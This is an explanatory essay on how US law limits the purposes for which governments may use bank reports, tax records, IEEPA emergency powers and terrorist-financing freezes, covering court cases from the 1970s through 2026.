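Section 6201 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires the Department of Justice to produce an annual report on the use of BSA data, including how often it leads to investigations, arrests and convictions. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Anthony (2026), a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, complained that after five years "we are still waiting on the statutorily required reports." But GAO found that the department began sending an annual report to Treasury in 2022, and that the second one had some figures on investigations that began with BSA data but no outcome figures for CTRs.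 So it seems that the department has produced reports, contrary to Anthony's testimony, but that Congress has not received the statistics it wanted.

Most law enforcement agencies can't provide statistics on how they use bank reports because they don't keep them. GAO estimated that only 13% of agencies with direct access to the reports track their own use of currency transaction reports (CTRs). Of the 23 agencies that described how they track it, two recorded anything about outcomes.

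To fill the gap, Anthony compares the 28.7 million reports that institutions filed in a year with the 275 investigations those reports started at the IRS's criminal division. The comparison covers only one agency and leaves out investigations in which a report helped later on. The government could easily answer it with the figures Congress asked for, if it had them. But even complete figures would measure only how useful the reports are, because Congress has not asked for a count of improper searches.

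### The privacy law that exempts BSA reports

Americans have no constitutional protection over how the government uses their bank records, so any purpose limit has to come from legislation. This follows from *United States v. Miller* (1976). Treasury agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey still and subpoenaed his cheques and deposit slips from two banks, which had copies because the Bank Secrecy Act required them to keep them. The Supreme Court held that Miller had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the banks' records. According to GAO's summary of the ruling, this is so even if a customer reveals information "on the assumption that it will be used only for a limited purpose".

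Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote that opinion, had joined Justice Harry Blackmun two years earlier in warning that extending the BSA's reporting rules significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions, though the Court upheld the rules at the time. Anthony argues that the system passed that point long ago. But when the Court gave phone location records more protection in 2018, it left *Miller* in place for banks.

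Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records now needs the customer's consent, a search warrant, a subpoena or summons, or a formal written request. For most of these, the customer gets notice and has ten days or two weeks to ask a court to stop the agency. An agency that later passes the records to another agency must normally certify their relevance and notify the customer.

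The Act also contains one strict limit on reuse. If a bank regulator finds records that may point to a federal crime, it can send them to the Justice Department or the Treasury without telling the customer. The Justice Department can then use them only for criminal cases and certain related civil penalties and forfeitures, and the Treasury can use them only for criminal investigations of money laundering and other financial crimes. When the case is over, the records go back to the regulator.

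The exceptions remove much of the Act's value. It protects individuals and partnerships of up to five people, but not companies. It binds federal agencies, but not state or local police. It largely exempts grand jury subpoenas, and investigators working on intelligence or international terrorism can get records more easily.

Under the exception in section 3413(d), nothing in the 1978 Act allows a bank to withhold information that a federal statute or rule requires it to report. This covers every CTR and SAR filed under the BSA. The Act's rule on transfers doesn't protect these reports either, because it applies only to records that an agency originally obtained under the Act. When FinCEN passes on a SAR, nobody has to certify its relevance under that rule or notify the customer. An agency that asks a bank for one person's statements has to follow the Act's procedures, but FinCEN receives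 more than 26 million reports a year without them.

The remedies are weak even where the Act applies. A customer who wins can collect $100 regardless of how many records the agency took, plus any actual damages, legal costs, and punitive damages if the violation was wilful. The Act makes its own remedies exclusive, so a court cannot throw out evidence just because an agency broke the Act.

### Section 314(a): asking every bank at once

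The databases hold only what banks have reported, but Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets investigators find accounts that no bank has reported. An agency sends FinCEN a name and certifies that credible evidence links the person to terrorism or money laundering. No judge has to approve the request. FinCEN sends a list of names to banks, generally every two weeks, and they have 14 days to search their records and report any matches. A match shows the agency where to look, but the agency needs a subpoena or something similar to get the records.

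In 2003, the FBI was investigating whether Michael Galardi, a strip club owner in Las Vegas, had bribed local politicians. Agents used section 314 of the PATRIOT Act to look for financial information about Galardi and several current and former officials. When this became public that November, Nevada politicians, including Senator Harry Reid, objected that Congress had passed the act to fight terrorism.

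They had a fair point about how the government had promoted the law, but its text gave them little support. Section 314(a) covers money laundering as well as terrorist acts, and bribery is on the list of specified unlawful activity, so the FBI could argue that it had stayed within the text. The investigation also led to a guilty plea from Galardi and prison terms for several former county commissioners. People who had understood section 314 as a counter-terrorism power lost a limit that Congress had never written into the law, in a case where it was hard to feel sorry for the targets.

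### Section 314(b): how fraud came under the safe harbour

Section 314(b) lets banks voluntarily share information with each other. Banks that register with FinCEN get a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, when they share information to identify and report possible money laundering or terrorist activity. The statute does not mention fraud, and many banks were wary of sharing information about suspected fraudsters.

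On June 12, 2026, FinCEN issued a new fact sheet telling banks that Section 314(b) covers suspected fraud. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains the reasoning. Money laundering includes certain transactions with the proceeds of specified unlawful activity, which includes fraud offences. A bank that shares information about suspected fraud is therefore sharing information about possible money laundering, and it does not have to identify any proceeds being laundered.

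The argument is sound until that last step. If a bank stops a scam before any money moves, there are no proceeds to launder. FinCEN has extended the protection for sharing information about laundering to cover information about crimes that might lead to it. The same reasoning would cover every other crime on a very long list, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury accepted this when it announced that banks may also share information about "other specified unlawful activities."

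No court had tested this reading when it appeared, as Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at a federal banking regulator, noted in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. He added that the statute's safe harbour covers money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself, and doubted that the fact sheet was very new. In December 2020, FinCEN had already expanded the kinds of information that banks could share, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information Sharing Safe Harbor* (2020). Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* describes a bigger change, a "notable departure" from guidance that FinCEN had issued only nine months before. The firm nevertheless tells clients that no existing rule or law has changed. Both statements are accurate, because FinCEN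 reinterpreted existing law without changing it.

There are good reasons for banks to share this information. Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The victim's account is often at one bank and the account receiving the money at another, so neither bank sees the whole scheme. The banks would prefer a statute to a fact sheet, which a later administration could rewrite. People who think a power should widen only by a public vote can also support a statute.

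McDermott notes that banks can share personal information, surveillance footage and monitoring alerts, even about someone with no connection to the bank receiving them. That bank can use the information to decide whether to open an account for the person, and neither bank has to tell them. If one bank wrongly suspects someone, other banks could turn that person away without ever explaining why.

A bank may still use the information it receives only to fight money laundering and the fraud behind it, and it still cannot reveal that a SAR exists. But the permitted uses have widened along with the safe harbour, because both depend on the same reading of "money laundering".

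### Tax records and the closed list

Congress took a much stricter approach to tax records. After the Nixon White House sought tax information on its opponents, Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code in 1976. The section makes tax returns and related information confidential and forbids officials to disclose them unless the code specifically allows it, so a new use needs an exception in the code. Wilful unlawful disclosure is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and a taxpayer can sue for at least $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure.

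Disclosing a SAR without authorisation is also a crime, but that offence protects the report's secrecy and does little to control how officials use it. In 2021 a court sentenced Natalie Edwards, a Treasury official who had given SARs to BuzzFeed News, to six months in prison. But an official who passes a SAR to another agency as part of their duties commits no offence.

One exception in section 6103 led to a major dispute. Section 6103(i)(2) lets an agency investigating a federal crime unrelated to tax ask the IRS for limited information, including a taxpayer's address. The request must include the taxpayer's name and address, even when the agency is asking for an address. Bramwell (2026) explains in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* that this requirement limits access to people the government has already specifically identified.

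In April 2025 the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement to use this exception for immigration enforcement. ICE, part of that department, sought addresses for roughly 1.28 million taxpayers, according to the Washington Examiner. The IRS began sharing records in August 2025 and disclosed 47,289. Under its procedure, the IRS accepted a request if the address field contained any five- or nine-digit number. According to a later ruling reported by Law & Crime, the number did not have to be a real zip code, and ICE did not have to give a street, city or state.

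Taxpayer groups, unions and immigrant organisations sued. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the sharing. *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025) found that the IRS had not explained why it was abandoning its policy of strict confidentiality, and that the disclosures did not meet the conditions of section 6103(i)(2). On February 5, 2026, Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts issued a second injunction. According to Thomson Reuters, she found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of separating data for criminal investigations from possible civil enforcement. This finding concerns the purpose of the exception, which covers crimes, while deportation is a civil process.

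Later that month the government won a separate case when the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to block the agreement. The court held that the IRS must disclose this kind of information when it receives a valid request. By then the IRS had admitted mistakenly sharing the personal information of thousands of immigrants, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*. On February 26 Kollar-Kotelly said the admission showed that the agency had broken the law. Farrell (2026), in *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*, puts the number of violations at about 42,000.

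The government had also appealed Kollar-Kotelly's order. At the hearing, its lawyers relied on the February ruling that the agreement was not a final agency action that a court could review. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*, Judge Patricia Millett, who had joined the February opinion, pointed to an IRS declaration describing how the sharing worked and replied, "Don't tell us this policy doesn't exist, here it is." In June the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration said the agreement did not meet confidentiality requirements for taxpayer data, according to Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says*.

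On September 8, 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the order. Its ruling concerned requests that the IRS had never properly checked, whereas the February decision concerned what the statute allows on a valid request. The court also warned of "steep civil and criminal consequences for willful disclosure", in a passage quoted by FedScoop. The warning has practical force because the felony requires wilfulness, and an official who repeats the practice after two rulings will find it hard to claim that it was a mistake.

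The closed list worked better than any protection for BSA reports. It gave outsiders grounds to sue and judges specific conditions to check. But the first injunction came about three months after the sharing began, when ICE already had the addresses. Under the February ruling, ICE can still obtain the information lawfully if it supplies real addresses and cites a criminal investigation. Keeping that information out of civil deportation cases then depends largely on ICE, which Talwani found incapable of doing so.

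The injunction in Washington stayed in place after the September ruling while the case continued, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus. The government's appeal against the Massachusetts injunction reached the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, on October 7. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's private tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

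## The "any other purpose" clause in US emergency economic law

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The Act let the President control transactions with enemy powers. Its purpose limit was easy to apply because it was clear whether the country was at war and with whom. That limit lasted until 1933, when Congress amended the Act during a banking crisis to let the President also use its powers in peacetime after declaring a national emergency.

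Presidents used the powers in the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) for many purposes. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2025) lists blocking international payments, seizing foreigners' assets, restricting exports, deterring people from hoarding gold and limiting foreign direct investment. In August 1971 President Nixon declared an emergency over the balance of payments and put a 10% surcharge on dutiable imports. His proclamation did not mention TWEA. Only after an importer sued did government lawyers rely on this law about wartime enemies to justify taxing goods from friendly countries.

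The importer won in 1974 and lost on appeal in 1975, as the U.S. Court of International Trade recounts in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. United States of America* (2025). The appeal judges upheld the surcharge largely because it was temporary and stayed within rates that Congress had set. They warned that an emergency declaration was not "a talisman enabling the President to rewrite the tariff schedules."

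By then congressional committees had discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. A House report described TWEA as "essentially an unlimited grant of authority". Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to govern how presidents declare and end emergencies. In 1977 it confined TWEA to wartime again and enacted the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for emergencies in peacetime.

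### The clause and the person it binds

Congress copied much of IEEPA's list of powers from TWEA, including the power to "regulate" importation, so most of the new restraint had to come from the conditions for using those powers. Section 1701(b) bans using them "for any other purpose" than to deal with a declared "unusual and extraordinary threat" and requires a new declaration for each new threat.

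The rule about new threats should stop a president from using an old emergency to justify something unrelated. But the President writes the declaration, so to freeze a new group's assets he can declare another emergency the same day instead of showing that the group fits an existing one. The clause does require him to give a public reason, and a court can later compare what he did with that reason.

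A president can avoid even the new declaration by expanding an existing emergency. On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border. Twelve days later he expanded it to cover "the failure of Canada to do more" against drug traffickers, and he expanded it again to cover similar failings by China. People could disagree about whether Canada's policing was a new threat that needed its own declaration, but the answer would have made little practical difference, since a separate declaration would have required only his signature.

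By September 1, 2025, presidents had declared 77 national emergencies under IEEPA, and 46 were still in force, according to a Congressional Research Service report by Casey and colleagues. In January 2024 the figures were 69 and 39, so presidents had since declared eight more while only one had ended. These emergencies often last nearly a decade. The oldest, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, is in its fifth decade, which is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement that a threat be "unusual".

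The targets have changed too. Early emergencies targeted foreign states and their governments. Presidents have since increasingly targeted individuals and groups, including terrorists, people who carry out cyberattacks, and certain people associated with the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes. The clause doesn't prevent this, because it requires the President to have declared a threat but doesn't require the threat to resemble the ones Congress had in mind in 1977.

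### How Congress lost its check

To guard against misuse, the National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end a president's emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the President. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that this kind of "legislative veto" was unconstitutional, because Congress can undo executive decisions only by passing legislation and presenting it to the President.

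Congress responded in 1985 by requiring a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators. The trade court observed that this leaves Congress with "no more than the ordinary power to legislate".

Other parts of the 1976 Act survive. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, though some experts regard renewal as a formality. Each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. Yet until 2023 Congress had never tried to terminate an emergency that invoked IEEPA.

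The veto problem explains only part of this. Congress has also directed presidents many times to impose sanctions under IEEPA, so it has often wanted the power used. One reform that Casey and colleagues discuss would end an emergency unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving its continuation. At present, an emergency can continue without any action by Congress.

### A court applies the clause

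Courts have rarely enforced the purpose clause. The clearest example came from the tariffs that President Trump imposed under IEEPA in 2025. He imposed one set, which the courts called the trafficking tariffs, in response to the emergency over drugs and crime. These tariffs were 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico, and 10%, later 20%, on goods from China. He imposed the other set, of at least 10% on imports from nearly every country, in response to "large and persistent" trade deficits.

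Five small businesses challenged the worldwide tariffs, and twelve states challenged both those and the trafficking tariffs. The states invoked the purpose clause against the trafficking tariffs, arguing that taxing ordinary imports did not "deal with" drug trafficking. They did not dispute that trafficking was an unusual and extraordinary threat.

When the challengers said that IEEPA gave the President unlimited power, the government's lawyers pointed to its limits, among them the requirement of an unusual and extraordinary threat. That was hard to reconcile with their argument that no court could ever question whether the President had met that requirement. They said the clause still mattered because it bound the President and could guide Congress when it reviewed an emergency. The judges asked what would happen if a president ignored it. Congress could pass another law, but the judges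 thought it "should not have to enact new statutes" to enforce limits it had already enacted.

The three judges ruled for the challengers on May 28, 2025. *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. United States of America* treats the clause as a condition that judges can apply, and the statute's wording was an important reason. Some laws let a president act when he "finds" or "determines" that something is true, which leaves the judgement to him, but section 1701(b) has no such words. Adding one of them to a new emergency power could remove judicial review.

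The judges then read "deal with" as requiring a direct link between the measure and the problem. Their example was a dam, which deals with flooding by holding back a river. Collecting duty on a lawful shipment does not stop a trafficker in any comparable way. The government replied that the tariffs put pressure on Canada, Mexico and China to act against traffickers, and the judges accepted that this might be sound diplomacy. But they reasoned that if pressure were enough, "everything is permitted," because a president could impose any burden on anyone until somebody else solved the problem.

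The government also suggested that tariffs would deter smugglers from hiding drugs in lawful goods. The judges found no basis for this in the orders, which described a general failure to stop trafficking. This part of the ruling shows why it helps to make a president state a purpose before acting. Government lawyers could not substitute a better purpose in court, although they had done so with TWEA in the 1970s.

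Courts usually defer to presidents on foreign threats, and these judges declined to decide whether the emergency was genuine or worth acting on. They treated the meaning of "deal with" as an ordinary question about the statute's text.

The courts struck down the worldwide tariffs mainly because the power to "regulate" importation could not include unlimited tariffs. They therefore never decided whether a trade deficit that the President called persistent could also be an "unusual and extraordinary" threat.

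### Sanctions are leverage too

The strongest criticism of the ruling came from people who also wanted the tariffs stopped. Just Security's *Court of International Trade's Flawed Ruling in Striking Down Trump's Tariffs* argues that most American sanctions are meant to create leverage. President Carter first used IEEPA against Iran in 1979 to help free the hostages in Tehran, but sanctions do not directly free hostages, just as sanctions on Russia do not directly stop the bombing of Ukrainian cities. If "deal with" requires a direct link, the critics say, the whole American sanctions system is in doubt. They would prefer that courts hold IEEPA unconstitutional for giving away too much of Congress's power.

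This is a good objection to the test as the judges worded it. They did mention one restriction that would pass, a limit on travel to Cuba that the Supreme Court had upheld in 1984 because it kept hard currency from the Cuban government. The same defense can apply to many freezes, because a government or armed group that cannot reach its money has less to spend. It would cover many of the sanctions on Russia. It fits the Iranian case less well, since guarding hostages costs little.

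A looser test might require that the measure fall on whoever is causing the threat. Carter's sanctions fell on Iran, which was holding the hostages. The trafficking tariffs fell first on American companies that imported lawful goods and were not accused of trafficking. This test would allow most sanctions but still rule out the tariffs.

A president could still get around it through the wording of the order. Trump's order on Canada described the threat partly as Canada's own failure to act, which makes pressure on Canada look like a direct response to the threat. Any test that compares a measure with its declared purpose is easier to pass when the same person writes both.

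### The higher courts decide on other grounds

The tariffs stayed in force during the appeals. On August 29, 2025, in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed with the lower court's result by seven votes to four. The majority held that the word "regulate" could not authorise tariffs "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". That holding covered both sets of tariffs, and the majority did not rule on whether the trafficking tariffs "dealt with" a threat. The four dissenters thought Congress had made an "eyes-open" choice to give the President a wide range of tools, some of them harsher than a tariff.

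In its 2025 petition in *Trump v. VOS*, the government asked the Supreme Court whether IEEPA authorised the tariffs and, if so, whether it unconstitutionally gave legislative power to the President. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Its reasons concern the type of measure the President used. None of the nine verbs in the statute mentions duties, and the government could not name another law in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The statute also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of it unconstitutional.

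Three of the six justices in the majority added that Congress would not grant such a large power in vague words, even in an emergency statute. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Chief Justice Roberts quoted the words "deal with" in describing how IEEPA works, but the Court's official summary of the decision records no ruling on the purpose clause.

IEEPA's limit on measures therefore stopped the tariffs, and a president who imposes a tariff under the Act now loses in court whatever his purpose. The Act's limit on purpose is about where it was before. One trial-level ruling favours it, and no higher court has decided whether that ruling read it correctly. Freezing property is the Act's most familiar use, so someone whose assets a president freezes for an improper purpose gains nothing from the tariff ruling and would have to rely on the purpose clause.

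The case also took nearly nine months from the first ruling to the last. Import taxes brought in more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 alone (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*). The government had to refund the importers that had paid the unlawful duties. A refund is a fairly complete remedy for a company that survived the wait, but a charity or small business with a frozen account may have closed by the time it wins.

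### Small parcels and the word "privilege"

The same three trade judges heard another IEEPA case in 2026. American law had let goods worth up to $800 enter free of duty. Trump used IEEPA to suspend that exemption, first for particular countries and then, from August 29, 2025, for all countries. Congress had already voted to repeal it starting in July 2027. Detroit Axle, a car parts distributor whose business depended on the exemption, sued to restore it.

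On August 13, 2026, the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled against the company in *Axle of Dearborn, Inc. v. Dep't of Com* (2026). The ruling relies on another item in IEEPA's list, the power to "nullify" or "void" the exercise of a "privilege" over foreign property. The customs statute calls duty-free entry a privilege. The judges also reasoned that suspending an exemption creates no new tax, because the small parcels become subject to duties that Congress had already authorised for larger ones. Axios' *Trump wins legal battle to keep cheap imports subject to tariffs* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court had not addressed this question in February.

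Detroit Axle made three arguments about the statute: that "privilege" meant only traditional property rights, that the suspension took over Congress's role, and that the exemption did not belong to individual importers. None of the three disputed that the suspension dealt with the declared threats, though the same judges had accepted that objection to the trafficking tariffs. The judges mentioned the purpose clause in a footnote, as one of several limits on the President.

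The argument might have failed anyway. Officials presented the suspension as a public safety measure, and a rule about small parcels is more obviously connected to smuggled drugs than a duty on Canadian timber is. A suspension covering every country would have been harder to connect to drugs, but the President also relied on the emergency he had declared over trade. A measure is easier to justify when it can be tied to either of two declared threats.

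### Moving to another statute

The President could tax imports without IEEPA. Days after losing in the Supreme Court, he imposed a 10% tariff on goods from around the world under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Congress wrote after Nixon's surcharge. Section 122 allows a temporary tariff to deal with "fundamental international payments problems", such as a large and serious balance-of-payments deficit, which broadly means that more money is leaving the country than entering it.

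Section 122 has its own purpose limit, but it also has two limits that need no interpretation. The tariff cannot exceed 15%, and it ends after 150 days unless Congress extends it. In February Trump announced that he would raise the rate to 15% but gave no date, according to Mondaq's *What happened this month in international trade February 2026* (2026). In mid-July Wiseman still reported a rate of 10%.

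The judges who disagreed most about IEEPA also disagreed about section 122. In May 2025 the trade court held that a tariff aimed at trade deficits had to comply with section 122, which suggested that the President could use that section instead. The four dissenters in the Federal Circuit, who would have upheld his IEEPA tariffs, thought the problems behind the worldwide tariffs were not balance-of-payments problems and that section 122 did not cover them. If their view had prevailed, the IEEPA tariffs would have stood, but replacing them with tariffs under section 122 would have been harder to defend.

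A different panel of the U.S. Court of International Trade then ruled against the replacement tariffs in *State of Oregon v. United States* (2026), but it granted a permanent injunction only to Washington State and two companies, Burlap and Barrel and Basic Fun. It dismissed the claims of Oregon and a number of other states. Two businesses have urged the Federal Circuit to uphold the ruling, arguing that the President misapplied a law about balance-of-payments deficits, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*.

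For most importers, the time limit mattered more than the lawsuit, because the injunction helped three plaintiffs while the deadline applied to everyone and required no proof of the President's motives. The tariffs were due to expire on July 24, 2026, and Wiseman thought Congress was unlikely to extend them so close to the midterm elections. A president could try to restart the time limit with a new proclamation, so a drafter who wants the limit to be effective should also restrict renewals.

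The administration responded to the deadline by turning to a third statute, section 301 of the same Act, which allows tariffs against countries that trade unfairly and has no 150-day limit. In August, 卜's Chinese-language news report *美法院裁定特朗普有权对800美元以下商品征税，去年已征逾10亿美元* described Trump as pursuing new tariffs under section 301 while lawsuits over them continued.

The move left the President less free to set tariffs, though one can also see it as evasion, since importers who won in the Supreme Court soon faced new tariffs. Under IEEPA he had raised the rate on most Chinese goods to 145% within about two months, changing it at will. Section 301 requires an investigation, a finding of unfair practices and a period for public comment, and it works country by country. Congress had set those conditions specifically for tariffs, and much of what the challengers wanted was for the President to have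 to follow them.

The substitution would be more troubling if the other statute had weaker limits than IEEPA. A purpose limit in one law cannot stop officials from doing the same thing under another, so a legislature that wants to prevent that has to say which law governs. The Federal Circuit's dissenters made this point about section 122, noting that Congress had not made it the only authority for tariffs aimed at payments deficits and declining to infer that it had.

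### Exemptions for aid and for information

IEEPA also places some things outside the President's reach whatever emergency he declares. Two of these exemptions, in section 1702(b), have fared very differently.

The exemption for humanitarian donations covers articles such as food, clothing and medicine that Americans give to relieve human suffering. It has been in the Act since 1977, but it does not apply if the President "determines" that the donations would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency. President George W. Bush determined this in Executive Order 13224, his September 2001 order on terrorist financing, and presidents have included similar language in many sanctions orders since. Charities then depend on licences from OFAC, which allow a good deal of aid. OFAC can change or withdraw these licences, which it could not do to a statutory exemption.

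Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. It covers books, films, artworks, news feeds and similar material in any format, except for some items under export control or espionage law. The President has no general power to override it by making a determination.

That exemption has been more effective in court. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, citing the risk that China could obtain Americans' data. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions before they took full effect, finding that they probably regulated informational materials indirectly, which the exemption also forbids. The exemption applies even when the President is dealing with a real threat, so the government's stated purpose was not enough to uphold the ban.

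Both rulings were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021 before an appeals court could settle the question. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The exemption had kept a president from acting alone, but it could not bind Congress, which had to debate the ban and vote on it.

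## Terrorist-financing freezes and the widening of their targets

IEEPA's purpose clause limits the threats for which a president may use the Act. Terrorist-financing freezes, which in the United States also rest mostly on IEEPA, limit the targets as well. The government may freeze someone's assets only if that person fits a category, such as people who commit or finance terrorist acts.

A category could strictly limit freezes if a legislature defined it and a court approved each name. But under the main American freezing order, the president wrote the definition and executive branch officials add the names. Officials also don't have to list everyone who fits a category, so they can choose which of their enemies to list without breaking any rule.

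### How a group gets onto the American lists, and off them

The Secretary of State can label a group a Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) under a 1996 law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025), the group must be foreign, must engage in terrorism or still have the capability and intent to do so, and must threaten US nationals or the country's defence, foreign relations or economic interests. President George W. Bush's Executive Order 13224 on terrorist financing created a separate label, Specially Designated Global Terrorist (SDGT). The State Department or the Treasury can apply this label to people, companies and charities as well as armed groups. Many groups have both labels.

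To designate a target, officials first choose one of the criteria in the law or the order. They then put together a file of evidence, which can mix classified intelligence with newspaper articles, and decide whether it gives them reason to believe that the target meets the criterion. No judge approves the decision, and the target gets no hearing beforehand. The target also gets no warning because, according to Bush's order, money can move instantly and notice would make the freeze ineffective.

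OFAC gives notice of a listing by publishing it. On August 26, 2026, it listed Autistici Inventati, an Italian collective that runs email accounts and websites for left-wing activists. The entry gave an address near Pisa, a website and a line of business, "Data processing, hosting and related activities". American banks then had to block any of the collective's property that they held. Banks have reason to be thorough, because OFAC can fine them for handling a blocked payment even if they made an honest mistake.

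Foreign banks are outside OFAC's direct reach, but the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* warns them too. A foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for a listed group can lose its accounts at American banks, which it needs to move dollars. An Italian bank breaks no Italian law by keeping a local email provider as a customer, but it would risk losing those American accounts to keep one small customer.

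An SDGT can seek removal from the list by petitioning OFAC, which put it there, or by suing. A court reviews the government's file deferentially and may read the classified parts without showing them to the target. An FTO can petition the Secretary of State, who must review each designation at least every five years even without a petition. Congress can also revoke an FTO designation by statute.

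The Congressional Research Service counted 81 foreign terrorist organizations on the State Department's list in September 2025 and 21 removals since 1997. Some of the removed groups, such as the Khmer Rouge, had ceased to exist. The department removed the Iranian opposition group Mujahedin-e Khalq in September 2012, after a federal appeals court ordered the Secretary of State to stop delaying a decision on its petition. It removed Yemen's Houthis in February 2021, 28 days after the outgoing Trump administration listed them, and relisted them in March 2025, after they attacked ships in the Red Sea and Trump returned to office.

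### The United Nations lists

The UN's first terrorism freeze had a narrow target and a clear condition for ending. In October 1999 the Security Council wanted the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, to hand over Osama bin Laden, whom American prosecutors had charged over the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa. Resolution 1267 ordered every country to freeze Taliban funds. The Council committed to lifting the freeze once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had complied.

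In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates, including al-Qaida. The Taliban lost power a year later, so the original demand that they hand over bin Laden no longer made sense. But in January 2002 the Council kept the freeze and removed its link to Afghanistan, so that it covered associates anywhere. In 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list, and in December 2015 it brought ISIL, or Islamic State, under the al-Qaida list. Including ISIL is easy to defend, since it grew out of al-Qaida's branch in Iraq and was at least as dangerous. Still, a measure meant to get one man handed over had become a permanent worldwide list, through changes that had each looked like a modest extension of the one before.

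A committee of all 15 Council members adds a proposed name to the list if no member objects. In the early years a government could propose someone with very little explanation. A listed person could not petition the committee and had to persuade a government to take up the case, and any member could block the removal.

Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted on September 28, 2001, is far more open-ended. It orders every state to freeze the assets of people who commit terrorist acts, attempt them, take part in them or facilitate them. It has no end date and no list of names, and it does not define terrorism. That omission is understandable, because governments had failed for decades to agree on a definition, and waiting for one would have left the money free to move. But it also let each government decide how far the duty went, and some have used the resolution to justify very broad laws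 at home.

### Executive Order 13224 and the people around the target

Bush signed Executive Order 13224 on September 23, 2001, twelve days after the attacks. Its annex named 27 targets: eleven armed groups, twelve individuals, three charities and a company. Nearly all of them were tied to al-Qaida or its allies, so a reader of the annex would have thought the order was about al-Qaida.

The order's text was much wider. It defines terrorism as a violent act, or an act dangerous to "human life, property, or infrastructure", that appears intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. Breaking equipment can therefore count even if nobody gets hurt. The order also covers anyone who acts for listed people or gives them "financial, material, or technological support", so officials can list a group's helpers and then anyone who helps those helpers.

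A recent series of designations shows how far this can go. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a militant group, has been an FTO since 1997. In October 2024 the United States and Canada sanctioned Samidoun, a Palestinian prisoners' network, as a front for the PFLP. In August 2026 Treasury designated Masar Badil, which OFAC records as an "Advocacy organization", because it was controlled by Samidoun or acted for it. The same day, Treasury designated two people because they were leaders of Masar Badil. It did not have to show that either had taken part in violence. The connections may all be accurate, since Treasury cites shared fundraising and executives, but each target only has to be connected to the one before it.

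The chain of association is shorter for activists in a Gaza flotilla. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Flotilla Organizers and Muslim Brotherhood Networks Supporting Hamas* announced sanctions on four people associated with the flotilla, which a group already on the American list organised. Treasury describes the voyage as an attempt to reach Gaza "in support of Hamas".

The original order went further, letting Treasury list people who were "otherwise associated with" a listed person. In 2006 a federal judge in Los Angeles found the phrase unconstitutionally vague. Treasury then wrote a regulation limiting it to people who owned or controlled a listed person, or who tried or conspired to help one, and the judge accepted that. In September 2019 President Trump's Executive Order 13886 replaced the phrase with narrower wording similar to the regulation's. This is one of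 the few times a court has narrowed the category and the change has lasted. The 2019 order also widened the category by adding leaders of listed groups and people who had trained with them, and it introduced the threat against foreign banks.

### Freezing first and deciding later

In October 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act amended IEEPA to let the President block property during an investigation. The government can now freeze assets before it has decided whether their owner qualifies as a target. The amendment sets no deadline for the investigation.

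Treasury used the power that December on two Illinois charities, the Global Relief Foundation and the Benevolence International Foundation, and designated them ten and eleven months later. Little remains of a charity that cannot pay its staff or receive donations for that long, even if investigators find no wrongdoing.

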